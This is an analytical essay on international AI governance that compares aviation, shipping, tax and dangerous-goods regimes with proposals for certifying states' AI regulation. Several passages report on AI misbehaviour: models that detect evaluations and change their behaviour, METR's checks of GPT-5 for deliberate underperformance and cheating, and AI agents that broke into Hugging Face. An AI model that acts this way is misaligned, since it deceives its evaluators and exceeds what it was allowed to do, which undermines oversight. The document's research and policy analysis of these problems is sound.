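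Russia contested the Council's jurisdiction, lost, and withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024. On 12 May 2025 the Council found that Russia had breached the Convention. This was its first decision on the merits of a dispute between member states. The Russian government dismissed the finding as biased, and in September 2025 it appealed to the International Court of Justice. Under Article 86 of the Convention, the appeal suspends the decision until the court rules. The last comparable appeals, which four Arab states brought against Qatar in 2018, took two years.

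The Council could do little in any case. The Netherlands and Australia wanted it to order Russia into talks on reparation, but it cannot make Russia pay. The Convention provides two sanctions. The first, a ban on airlines that defy a final ruling, is poorly suited to this dispute because no airline fired the missile. The second would allow ICAO's Assembly to suspend Russia's vote if Russia defied a final decision. Russia would lose little more by this, since it had already lost its Council seat in 2022 and failed to regain it in 2025. European and North American governments closed their airspace to Russian airlines in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, without waiting for ICAO.

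Russia nevertheless remains a member. Its airlines still fly to China, Turkey and the Gulf, and need those countries to recognise their certificates. Russia can reject one ruling and keep most of the practical benefits of membership.

### Which bodies the United States left

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them part of the UN system. The list included the UN climate treaty, the scientific panel that advises on climate change, and the UN's agencies for population and for women. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the government had found these bodies redundant, wasteful, badly run, captured by hostile interests or a threat to American sovereignty.

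The list did not include ICAO, the IMO, the IAEA, the OPCW or the International Telecommunication Union, which allocates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. The administration gave no separate reason for staying in each one. Officials told the Associated Press that they wanted to spend money on gaining influence in standard-setting bodies where the United States competes with China, and named the telecommunication union and the IMO as examples. The government chose to stay in the IMO less than three months after its campaign against the framework.

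Technical work did not protect every organisation from US withdrawal. The list also included small bodies that collect statistics on cotton, lead and zinc, and one through which Asian governments share reports of piracy. Later that month, the United States completed a separate withdrawal from the World Health Organization, even though that body coordinates the response to epidemics. The United States stayed in organisations where leaving would have let rivals write rules that American companies must follow abroad.

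### An exemption from the minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinationals with annual revenue of at least 750 million euros should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. They negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich states that also hosts wider tax talks.

The negotiators expected some countries to hold out and designed the minimum tax to work without them. A government that refused to apply it would only give revenue to other governments. For example, if a company earns 100 million euros in a tax haven and pays 5 per cent there, it is 10 million euros short of the 15 per cent minimum. The haven may collect the difference. If it does not, the country where the company's group has its headquarters may, and if that country also declines, other countries where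 the group operates can share the money.

This put pressure on the United States, whose Congress had never adopted the rules. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no force there, and in May the House of Representatives passed a bill to impose extra taxes on investors from countries that imposed such charges on American companies. The other G7 governments gave way in June, agreeing to exempt groups headquartered in the United States from other countries' charges, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. In January 2026 the wider group of 147 countries and territories accepted the arrangement.

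American groups must still pay any minimum tax charged by the country where they earn the profit, so a haven with such a tax would still collect the 10 million euros in the example. The US government justified the exemption by pointing to its own minimum tax on foreign profits. That tax is looser because it largely pools those profits, so a company can offset a low rate in one country with a high rate in another. The deal survived, but the United States, which has the most large multinationals, obtained special terms.

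### When powerful states comply

| Case | Cost of the rule to the powerful state | What it gains by staying in | Could others act without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping emissions, United States | Dearer freight and less demand for its fuels | A say in all other shipping rules | Partly, by charging ships in their own ports |
| MH17, Russia | An admission of guilt and possibly reparation | Recognition of its aircraft and crews | They could close their airspace, but not collect reparation |
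| Aviation and telecommunication standards, United States | Low, since its companies help to write them | Influence that might otherwise go to China | Yes, they could write the standards themselves |
| Minimum tax, United States | Higher tax bills abroad for its companies | An exemption for those companies | Yes in law, but they feared retaliation |

In these cases, what a state would lose by obeying a rule explains its refusal better than its military or economic power does. North Korea and Iran are far weaker than the United States, and both refused inspectors when the stakes were high enough. The benefits of membership seem to keep a state in an organisation without making it obey every rule. The last column comes closest to explaining the terms a state accepts. American negotiators sought a bargain on tax because other countries could otherwise have taxed American companies, but on shipping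 they could block the global rule and leave Europe to act alone.

Political scientists draw opposite lessons from cases like these. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly keep their treaties because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. On this reading, a technical body works only where states' interests already coincide. The IMO's record fits this view, since governments accepted a duty to report lost containers but disagreed over a duty to pay for emissions. Downs and his colleagues did not rule out demanding agreements, but argued that they need stronger enforcement because states are more tempted to cheat when an agreement requires more sacrifice.

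Martha Finnemore argued that international bodies also change what governments want. In *International Organizations as Teachers of Norms* (1993), she studied why so many states created national science ministries or councils after the mid-1950s. The timing matched a campaign by UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, to persuade governments that a modern state directs its science. It did not match the states' scientific or economic needs, and even countries with almost no scientists created these bodies. But a science council is cheap and threatens nobody, so her evidence does not show that similar persuasion would get states to accept an expensive rule.

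The shipping case shows that a change of mind may not last. The United States joined the unanimous vote for net zero in 2023, then opposed the measures for reaching it two years later under a different president. The change among shipowners has lasted longer. European regulation altered their interests more reliably than discussion at the IMO altered those of the United States. In December 2026 their main international association was still asking for global rules, largely because its members already face regional ones and need to know which ships to order.

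The shipping case gives other governments a reason to start by regulating frontier AI companies' access to their own markets, as the EU did with ships' access to its ports. But a port state can charge a foreign ship for fuel it burned on the way to port, while no government has comparable power over a model that a foreign company is still training.

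## How does regulating cargo differ from regulating capability?

Ships and aircraft carry petrol, chlorine, fireworks and batteries across borders under rules that nearly every country applies. A United Nations expert committee writes the common core of those rules, the Model Regulations, and revises it every two years. The Model Regulations do not bind anyone directly. The IMO adapts them for ships in its International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code, which SOLAS makes mandatory, and ICAO adapts them for aircraft in its Technical Instructions.

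This system relies on physical facts about packaged goods, whereas an AI body would have to regulate what a model can do. Supporters of such a body may still be tempted to copy the system because it is one of the clearest successes of international technical rule-making.

### How dangerous goods travel

The Model Regulations sort goods into nine classes by their main hazard. Explosives are Class 1 and flammable liquids are Class 3, while Class 9 covers hazards that fit no other class. Each substance or article also has a four-digit UN number, so a firefighter in any country who sees 1203 on a tanker knows that it holds petrol. The UN's *Manual of Tests and Criteria* describes how laboratories should test goods whose classification depends on how they behave. Many substances also have a packing group (great, medium or minor danger) that determines how strong their packaging must be.

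The shipper, the company that sends the goods, does most of the compliance work. It must find the right UN number, choose suitable packaging, mark and label it, and sign a declaration of what is inside. Airline or port staff compare the papers with the outside of the package and refuse it if something is wrong. Government inspectors open only a small share of packages.

### The lithium-ion battery, UN 3480

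Lithium-ion batteries shipped on their own are classified as UN 3480, in Class 9. A damaged or badly made cell can heat up until it burns, and the heat can ignite nearby cells. In September 2010 a UPS cargo plane crashed in Dubai, killing both pilots, after a fire broke out in cargo that included many lithium batteries.

Before a company may ship a battery in the normal way, the battery's design must pass the tests in section 38.3 of the UN manual. cetecom advanced's laboratory guide, *Testing according to UN 38.3*, lists eight tests. Technicians expose samples to low air pressure, temperature swings, vibration and shock, then short-circuit and overcharge them. They also crush single cells and force them to discharge past empty. The low-pressure test keeps the battery at 11.6 kilopascals, roughly the air pressure at 15,000 metres, for more than six hours, according to Eurofins' *UN Lithium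 Battery Transportation Testing*. A battery fails if it leaks, ruptures or catches fire.

The *Battery Guidance Document* (2025) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, summarises the limits that still apply to air shipment of a battery that passes. The shipper may charge it to no more than 30 per cent of its rated capacity, so a 200 watt-hour battery may hold at most 60 watt-hours. A package may contain up to 35 kg of batteries of that size, and only cargo aircraft may carry it. Shippers need approval from the states concerned to exceed either limit. The manufacturer must also make available a summary naming the test laboratory and giving the results.

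The passenger-aircraft ban still applied in 2026, according to Hazmat University's *Lithium Battery Air Transport*. Since 1 January 2026, the charge limit has also covered battery-powered vehicles and batteries packed with equipment. ICAO had previously only recommended it for these (The Compliance Center's *Stricter SoC Limits for Lithium Ion Batteries*).

Regulators added these limits because the design tests simulate the ordinary stresses of a journey and do not measure how severe a fire would be. The US regulator, PHMSA, explained in *Hazardous Materials Enhanced Safety Provisions for Lithium Batteries Transported by Aircraft* (2019) that a fire involving many batteries may overwhelm an aircraft's fire suppression system and destroy the aircraft. ICAO's Council adopted the passenger ban in February 2016 against the wishes of battery makers. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the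 makers' association complained that the Air Navigation Commission had overridden ICAO's own panel of dangerous goods experts.

### Why the system works

The hazard in cargo comes from a physical object. A battery of a given design and charge is as dangerous in Lagos as in Seoul. Two laboratories that follow the test manual should get the same result, so a Brazilian airline can rely on a Korean test. The battery also has to pass through a warehouse and an airport, where someone can stop it.

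Dishonest shippers are the main weakness of cargo rules. Battery makers complained that the 2016 ban did nothing about poor enforcement of the existing rules, and a shipper can evade all of them by labelling batteries as toys. An inspector can still find the batteries by opening the box.

### A model's ability depends on how people use it

An AI model has no equivalent of a battery's rated capacity. The same model may fail at a task when it has to answer immediately, but succeed when it can reason at length, search the web or run its own code. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes work on how test results change with the choice of scaffold, the software that gives a model such tools.

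In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a model after its initial training. Most of those they examined raised performance on the relevant test by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Any further training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A regulator could therefore test a model in March and find in September that users were doing things with it that the test had not revealed, even though the developer had not changed the model.

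Testing with the best available tools, and repeating the tests at intervals, reduces this problem. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compares the safety policies of twelve companies, seven of which commit to drawing out a model's full capability when they evaluate it. Success depends on the testers' skill, which a manual cannot standardise the way it standardises air pressure.

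### What a failed test proves

Capability tests are good at proving that a model has an ability but much worse at proving that it lacks one. Technicians who short-circuit a battery can see whether it survives. But if a model fails to produce a workable plan for a weapon, testers learn only that their own prompts and tools did not lead it to produce one.

Capability measurements become less precise as models approach the top of the scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in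 the set, so the data gave no clear upper limit. METR had already enlarged the set, but newer models had nearly exhausted the larger version too.

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models also detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that even full access to a model's parameters and training logs does not solve this. On this view, forcing companies to disclose more is no longer the right remedy.

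METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 gives some reason to think that Rost goes too far. METR used another AI model to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also caught many cases of cheating (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Disclosure was useful in this case, but the method works only if a model's reasoning is visible and reflects what it is doing, and METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist.

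Physical products can also be designed to cheat tests. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they ran, which researchers exposed by measuring exhaust on the road. Engineers had written that software, so investigators could find it in the code. But an AI model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet reliably find this behaviour by reading the model's parameters.

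### Copies cross borders unseen

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, which are numbers set during training. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could send them abroad in about eleven minutes without passing through customs.

Governments can still make such a transfer illegal. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department announced export controls on the parameters of the most advanced unpublished models, but it abandoned the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. Such a law lets a government punish a leak but not recall the copies. Most foreign users never receive a copy anyway. They send questions to a data centre, often in another country, and get answers back.

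### Risk before release

Cargo rules apply from the moment someone offers goods for transport. Local fire inspectors are responsible for what happens inside a battery factory. Some of the danger from frontier AI arises while the model is still inside the company. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to stop the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

A slower risk is that companies use their models to build better models and leave outsiders less time to react. On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which was possible only because the company allowed it access. METR's four researchers concluded that development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out.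 Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, so nobody outside can check the estimate.

Some company policies already cover this stage. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development at the risk level it calls Critical, even if the company does not plan to release the model.

### Earlier limits on capability

Governments have agreed before to limit what a technology can do. Since 1987 the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that now has 35 members, has discouraged exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg, roughly the weight of an early nuclear warhead, for at least 300 km. Members must judge the most a missile could do, including the extra range it would gain with a lighter load. An AI regulator would want to know something close to this about an AI system. Engineers can calculate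 a missile's limits from its fuel, engine and weight.

A published limit also encourages designs that fall just short of it. Russia and India gave their BrahMos cruise missile an official range of 290 km, just under the 300 km threshold of the Missile Technology Control Regime. India joined the regime in 2016 and tested a longer-range version the following year.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers to 35,000 tons each and their cruisers to 10,000. Tonnage was a proxy for fighting power that outsiders could check. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936, British dockyard staff calculated that it was well over the limit. But the link between tonnage and fighting power weakened as technology changed. The treaty capped the tonnage of aircraft carriers but not the performance of their aircraft, which by 1942 could sink battleships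 from beyond the range of any gun. Japan had given notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

American export controls on computers are the closest and least encouraging precedent. In 1996 the United States required a licence to sell computers rated above 7,000 million theoretical operations a second to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary business machines soon reached that speed, and by early 2002 the government had raised the threshold to 190,000 million. Officials also had to revise their controls on AI chips. After the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, Nvidia produced a version of its chip with a slower connection to other chips, which put it just under the limit, and officials had to rewrite the rule a year later.

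### Counting computation

AI laws have borrowed the same approach. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, counted in operations, at which a model falls under a rule. A standard estimate for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust the parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took an estimated 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

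The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the European threshold but less than two fifths of the Californian one.

Developers can work out how much computation training will take before it starts, and outsiders can check the figure against the chips and time used. But each year it becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls to an eighth in two years, and a developer could then match Llama 3.1 405B with about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations,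 less than half the European threshold.

The formula also leaves out computation at the time of use. Running the same model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a million tokens of reasoning on a hard problem take about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is negligible next to the training run, but it can determine whether the model solves the problem, and a user can repeat it thousands of times without bringing the model any closer to a threshold.

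Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The experts disagreed about the proper role of compute thresholds, but widely agreed that a regulator should not use computation alone to decide whether a system is unacceptably risky. The survey dates from autumn 2024, and the researchers admit that their questions may have implied that thresholds are a good idea. Since then, the spread of models that reason at length has strengthened the case against relying on training computation alone. Training computation is still a reasonable way to decide which models to examine more closely.

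### Thresholds based on ability

Capability thresholds are meant to regulate the danger directly. Nine of the twelve company policies in METR's comparison used them. The table paraphrases the levels of help with weapons at which four companies promised stronger safeguards, based on their policies as of December 2025.

| Company | Level of help |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
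| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI |
| Microsoft | Gives an expert meaningful help with a novel weapon, or a moderately skilled person meaningful help with a known one |

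These descriptions do not depend on how a model acquired its ability, so they cover gains from better methods and longer reasoning. But "significantly" and "meaningful" require judgement, and the companies measure from different starting points. Meta's test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Under that wording, a company could argue that its model adds nothing because a rival's model already offers the same help, and each release would make the next easier to justify. OpenAI avoids this problem by using 2021 as a fixed point of comparison.

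Public rules have so far left most of these choices to developers. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, commits signatories to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing their own thresholds. A developer that chooses both the threshold and the test has a reason to find its model just below the threshold. Most experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues thought that companies should not set thresholds alone, and named conflicts of interest as a leading problem.

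An international body could at least agree on one starting point and one test procedure for each threshold. Unlike battery regulators, though, it would still lack a pass mark that does not depend on the tester.

### A hundredfold in two years

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Over the two years or so that ICAO takes to adopt a standard, that rate gives:

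growth in task length = 2^(24 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 2^6.7 ≈ 100

A rule written around tasks that take a person one hour would therefore take effect when models could manage tasks of about 100 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the increase would have been about elevenfold.

The result is sensitive to the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, though a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. If a 10 per cent margin also applies to the 3.6-month figure, growth over two years would be between about 67-fold and 170-fold.

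A model that can complete tasks a hundred times longer is also not necessarily a hundred times more able. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

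A more basic objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 to 41 times longer than the tasks AI systems manage inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's figures support him on task length. In October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is far shorter than the horizons in METR's tests.

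The same figures still show rapid growth. Agents completed 23 per cent of those tasks in March, and in October they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long, which take four to eight hours (OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)). That implies that the length of task agents could complete at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months. If that pace continued, task length would grow more than tenfold over a two-year rule cycle. Naam's evidence makes the hundredfold figure doubtful for real work, but a rule that specified a particular test would still go out of date.

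### Rules that state a goal

Regulators can respond by writing the aim into the rule and leaving the method open. The IMO has done this for ships that sail with little or no crew. Its existing rules assume people are on board, for instance to keep a lookout by sight and hearing. Its new code requires a remotely controlled or autonomous ship to be as safe as a conventional one, and lets designers show how their ship meets that standard.

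The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026, after nearly a decade of discussions and trials, and it took effect for cargo ships on 1 July. The code is voluntary for now. The committee was then due to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan how states would gather experience with it. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives July 2030 as the latest expected date for adopting a mandatory version, and 1 January 2032 for its entry into force. States evidently do not agree on goals any faster than on detailed rules, though goals may last longer.

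Some difficult questions also remain open. The code leaves the master responsible for the ship at all times, even from on shore. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* points out that a fully autonomous ship leaves little for a human to do, and that one under human control may not count as autonomous. It also questions how a code written by a technical committee fits with the law of the sea.

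An AI body could similarly set the goal that no model should give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and let experts update the tests in separate guidance. This would make the rule easier to write, but it would be harder to decide whether a developer had met it, and two national regulators could examine the same model and disagree. Foreign states accept an aircraft's certificate partly because they know what standard it represents. They would learn less from an AI certificate based on a broad goal.

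ICAO can sometimes change detailed rules quickly, because its Council can amend the Technical Instructions without the long procedure required for standards. After ICAO's Assembly discussed battery fires in aircraft cabins in autumn 2025, a panel of experts analysed the problem, and on 27 March 2026 the Council approved new limits on the power banks that passengers carry. The limits applied the same day (addendum to ICAO's *Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods by Air*, 2026). Six months is very fast for an international body, but at the rate METR reports, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would have roughly tripled in that time.

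### Where the contrast is overdrawn

Cargo regulators also struggle with changing technology. The UN's battery tests suited small cells, but by the 1990s manufacturers were building much larger ones for electric vehicles. According to a UN committee paper (1997), the existing tests posed "serious practical obstacles" to shipping the larger cells. In March 2017, a UN working group first met to work on a new system for classifying lithium batteries by how dangerous they are. According to ICAO documents, it was still revising a draft in 2024.

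Some dangerous cargo can also change after it leaves the laboratory. Class 6 includes infectious substances, and anyone who obtains a small sample of a virus may be able to grow more. Regulators therefore control who may send and receive samples as well as how people pack them. The equivalent for AI would be rules about who may have a copy of a model and how securely they must keep it. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison already contained commitments to protect a model's parameters from theft.

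Frontier AI also has a large physical side. Developers train the most capable models on tens of thousands of advanced chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. A handful of factories make the chips, and customs officers can stop shipments at borders. An inspector could count the chips in a building much as IAEA inspectors count fuel rods. The inspector would then know how much computation the owner could carry out, but very little about what a model trained on those chips can do.

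## How would a body that sets AI standards and certifies states work?

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. António Guterres soon supported the idea, and researchers suggested other models, including ICAO. Less than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that the search for a single institution had faded because AI raised too many different problems and involved too many parties. The break-in at Hugging Face helped revive the search in 2026.

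Two surveys from 2023 still cover the options well. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, describes four possible bodies and the tasks each could take on. Several of its eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, sorts the wider literature into seven models. The table matches the seven models to the four bodies and adds a familiar organisation that does similar work.

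| What the body would do | Closest body in Ho and colleagues | Similar organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Build scientific consensus | Commission on Frontier AI | The UN's climate science panel |
| Build political consensus and norms | None | The G7 |
| Coordinate policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | ICAO, IMO, FATF |
| Enforce standards and restrictions | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it also monitors | IAEA |
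| Stabilise crises and respond to emergencies | None | The Financial Stability Board |
| Carry out joint research | AI Safety Project | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Spread benefits and access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

States have to contribute little beyond money to a science panel or a shared laboratory. But a body that coordinates regulation needs governments to change their laws, so its designers have to explain why governments would do that.

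### The International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed answer. It proposes an International AI Organization that would agree on minimum standards and then certify states that met them. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, the organization would assess a state's regulatory system rather than a company or product. Two co-authors worked for Microsoft, which later published a book with chapters on ICAO and the FATF as models for AI.

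The main reason given for auditing states rather than companies is to protect developers' secrets. Anyone who checks a frontier model thoroughly will learn how the developer trained it, and an international inspector could carry that knowledge to a rival country. If only the host state's regulator enters the company, the international body sees the regulator's laws, staff and records but not the developer's methods. National regulators can also act faster than an agency that has to refer violations to the Security Council.

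As an example of a minimum standard, Trager and colleagues suggested that every state should license three things:

- models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations;
- companies that train models above a set amount of computation;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

A developer would have to tell its regulator in advance about the data, training method and hardware it planned to use, and the developer or a third party would assess the risks. Data centres would refuse unlicensed customers and report anyone training a frontier model. The suggested threshold of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the one in the EU's AI Act, and Meta used almost forty times the suggested amount to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the threshold, but the example shows why such a number belongs in an annex.

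Auditors would check whether a state had adopted the standards and could reliably enforce them. A small country without enough specialists could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, but the country would impose any penalties itself.

### Trade conditions

The organisation would have no power to punish anyone, so its members would enforce its standards. They would ban imports of goods and services whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to those states.

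Sanctions are usually weaker because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues proposed making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification. A member that kept buying AI from an uncertified state would then risk losing its own certificate, so governments would have to coordinate to avoid enforcement. They acknowledged that this works only while the large markets remain members, since if a few left, others could follow. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major states could begin with a very partial consensus and rely on trade to bring in the rest.

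The import ban is broad. If a Dutch hospital bought X-ray software from a Canadian firm, and the software sent each image to a model built in an uncertified state, the ban would cover the software. Read literally, it would also cover a car whose engineers had used the same model to design the brakes.

Trager and colleagues pointed to the timber trade, where certificates follow wood from the forest to the shop. AI is harder to trace than wood because a developer can train a new model partly on the answers of an older one, and people who examine the finished product may not be able to tell. A narrower ban, on AI services and on products that run a model, would exert less pressure but be much easier to apply.

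World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow trade restrictions that are necessary to protect life or health, and others that a state considers necessary for its essential security. Trager and colleagues thought that bans based on agreed international standards would probably be allowed. A WTO panel would consider how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far the ban restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would achieve the same aim.

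A trade dispute over shrimp suggests what problems such a scheme could face. In 1989 the US Congress banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from drowning in nets, and the State Department certified countries rather than individual shipments. Four Asian countries complained to the WTO. In 1998 its appeal judges accepted the aim of the ban but ruled against the way the United States applied it. American officials had demanded essentially the same rules as their own, and had turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the country of origin lacked a certificate. The United States corrected both faults, and the judges upheld the revised scheme in 2001.

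An AI body would be wise to learn from this and accept different laws that achieve the same result. It might also have to let a careful company from an uncertified state show that it meets the standards itself. That would weaken the design, because the companies with the most influence over their government could buy an audit for themselves instead of pressing for a better law. Members could avoid this by relying on the security exception, but that would encourage others to use it just as freely. Retaliation may matter more than a legal victory in any case, because the WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019, after the United States blocked new judges.

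### Trager's proposal of December 2026

In Foreign Affairs on 3 December, Trager (2026) proposed a version that he thought governments could build within months. Ministers or heads of government would found it by declaration, as the G7 founded the FATF. It would assess states, certify those that met its standards and list those that did not. It would not send inspectors into companies.

Trager's examples of standards match the dangers of 2026 more closely than the licences of 2023 did. States could be required to ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and to make companies accept monitoring and safety evaluations by third parties. They could also be required to ensure that, when AI builds its own successors with little human involvement, the process is strictly overseen and people can stop it.

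Members could refuse AI products from badly regulated places and withhold what those places need to build their own. The Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, Germany the optics, South Korea the memory, and Japan and Taiwan essential materials. States that complied would get easier access to models, computing power and trade deals, according to a summary on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари* ("A 'grey list' for AI, as with money laundering").

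Companies that rent out computing power would supply much of the evidence. They would analyse activity on their systems and report violations, as banks report suspicious payments. Leading developers would share other information directly under agreements. If every member imposed the same duty on providers, none would lose customers to a rival that monitored them less. Trager also hopes for a global register of computing power eventually.

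Banks are an imperfect model for this kind of reporting because they usually have no ties to the customers they report on. For the largest training runs, a cloud provider would often be reporting on itself or on a company it partly owns. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in developers that rent theirs. The number of reports is also a problem. American banks, money transfer firms, casinos and other businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up.

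An AI body could have members and some standards within months, but its first public list of uncooperative states might take much longer. The FATF published its first forty recommendations in 1990, within a year of its founding, but did not publish its first list of uncooperative countries until June 2000.

### A listing, step by step

Norland, an invented country, is home to one frontier developer and has no law requiring the company to report serious incidents. Norland has joined the body, whose members have adopted incident reporting as a standard. The timetable below is also invented, but its one-year deadline follows the FATF's practice.

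| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Auditors read Norland's laws and interview its regulator |
| 4 | They report that companies have no duty to disclose incidents |
| 6 | Members adopt the report and give Norland a year to pass a law |
| 18 | The bill is stuck in parliament, and members put Norland on the public list |
| 21 | Members stop buying Norland's AI services and stop selling it advanced chips |
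| 24 | Parliament passes the law |
| 30 | Auditors confirm that the regulator has received reports and acted on them, and members lift the measures |

The developer earns $1 billion a year, of which $600 million comes from customers in member states. Nine months of trade measures cost it $450 million, while complying with a reporting law would have cost perhaps $5 million a year, so it has a strong incentive to lobby for the law before month 18. The members lose little, because their hospitals and banks can switch to another country's models.

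If the host state were the United States, auditors could first easily find out from published laws and executive orders whether the federal government requires incident reports, as Trager points out. But California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. The auditors would have to decide whether to count a state law that other U.S. states need not copy and that Congress could override.

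The process would probably stop at month 6. Trager's design would give the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, according to the Bulgarian summary, although neither would be exempt from the rules. American delegates could block the report on their own country unless the state under review had to stand aside. Even if it did, an ally could block the report for them. The FATF also decides by consensus. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but declined Ukraine's repeated requests to put Russia on its black list.

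If members did list the United States, they could not easily replace American services, because the United States and China together hold more than four fifths of the world's computing power for AI. Replacing them would be hardest if members had listed China too. Taiwan could in theory withhold the chips that American developers depend on, but it relies on the United States for its defence. The Dutch chip-printing machines contain American parts, which gives the American government a say over who may buy them. American officials would probably also retaliate, as they threatened to do over shipping emissions and the minimum tax.

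Members would most likely give the United States more time or accept Californian law as good enough. That might matter little for incident reporting, because the burden is small and American developers that sell abroad would probably rather report than argue. A standard that slowed their research would be a far greater burden, and members would have no better means of enforcing it.

### "ICAO for AI" and reporting without blame

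People who call for an "ICAO for AI", as the newsletter Regroup Playbook does, mostly want this arrangement of shared standards, national regulators and audits of states. The idea also has some support in China. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) names ICAO and the IMO as guides for setting common standards and tracing the causes of accidents. The work was led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who had also worked on the 2023 design with Trager. They concluded that no existing body could simply be copied, because AI is autonomous and spreads into every field, and they wanted the United Nations at the centre.

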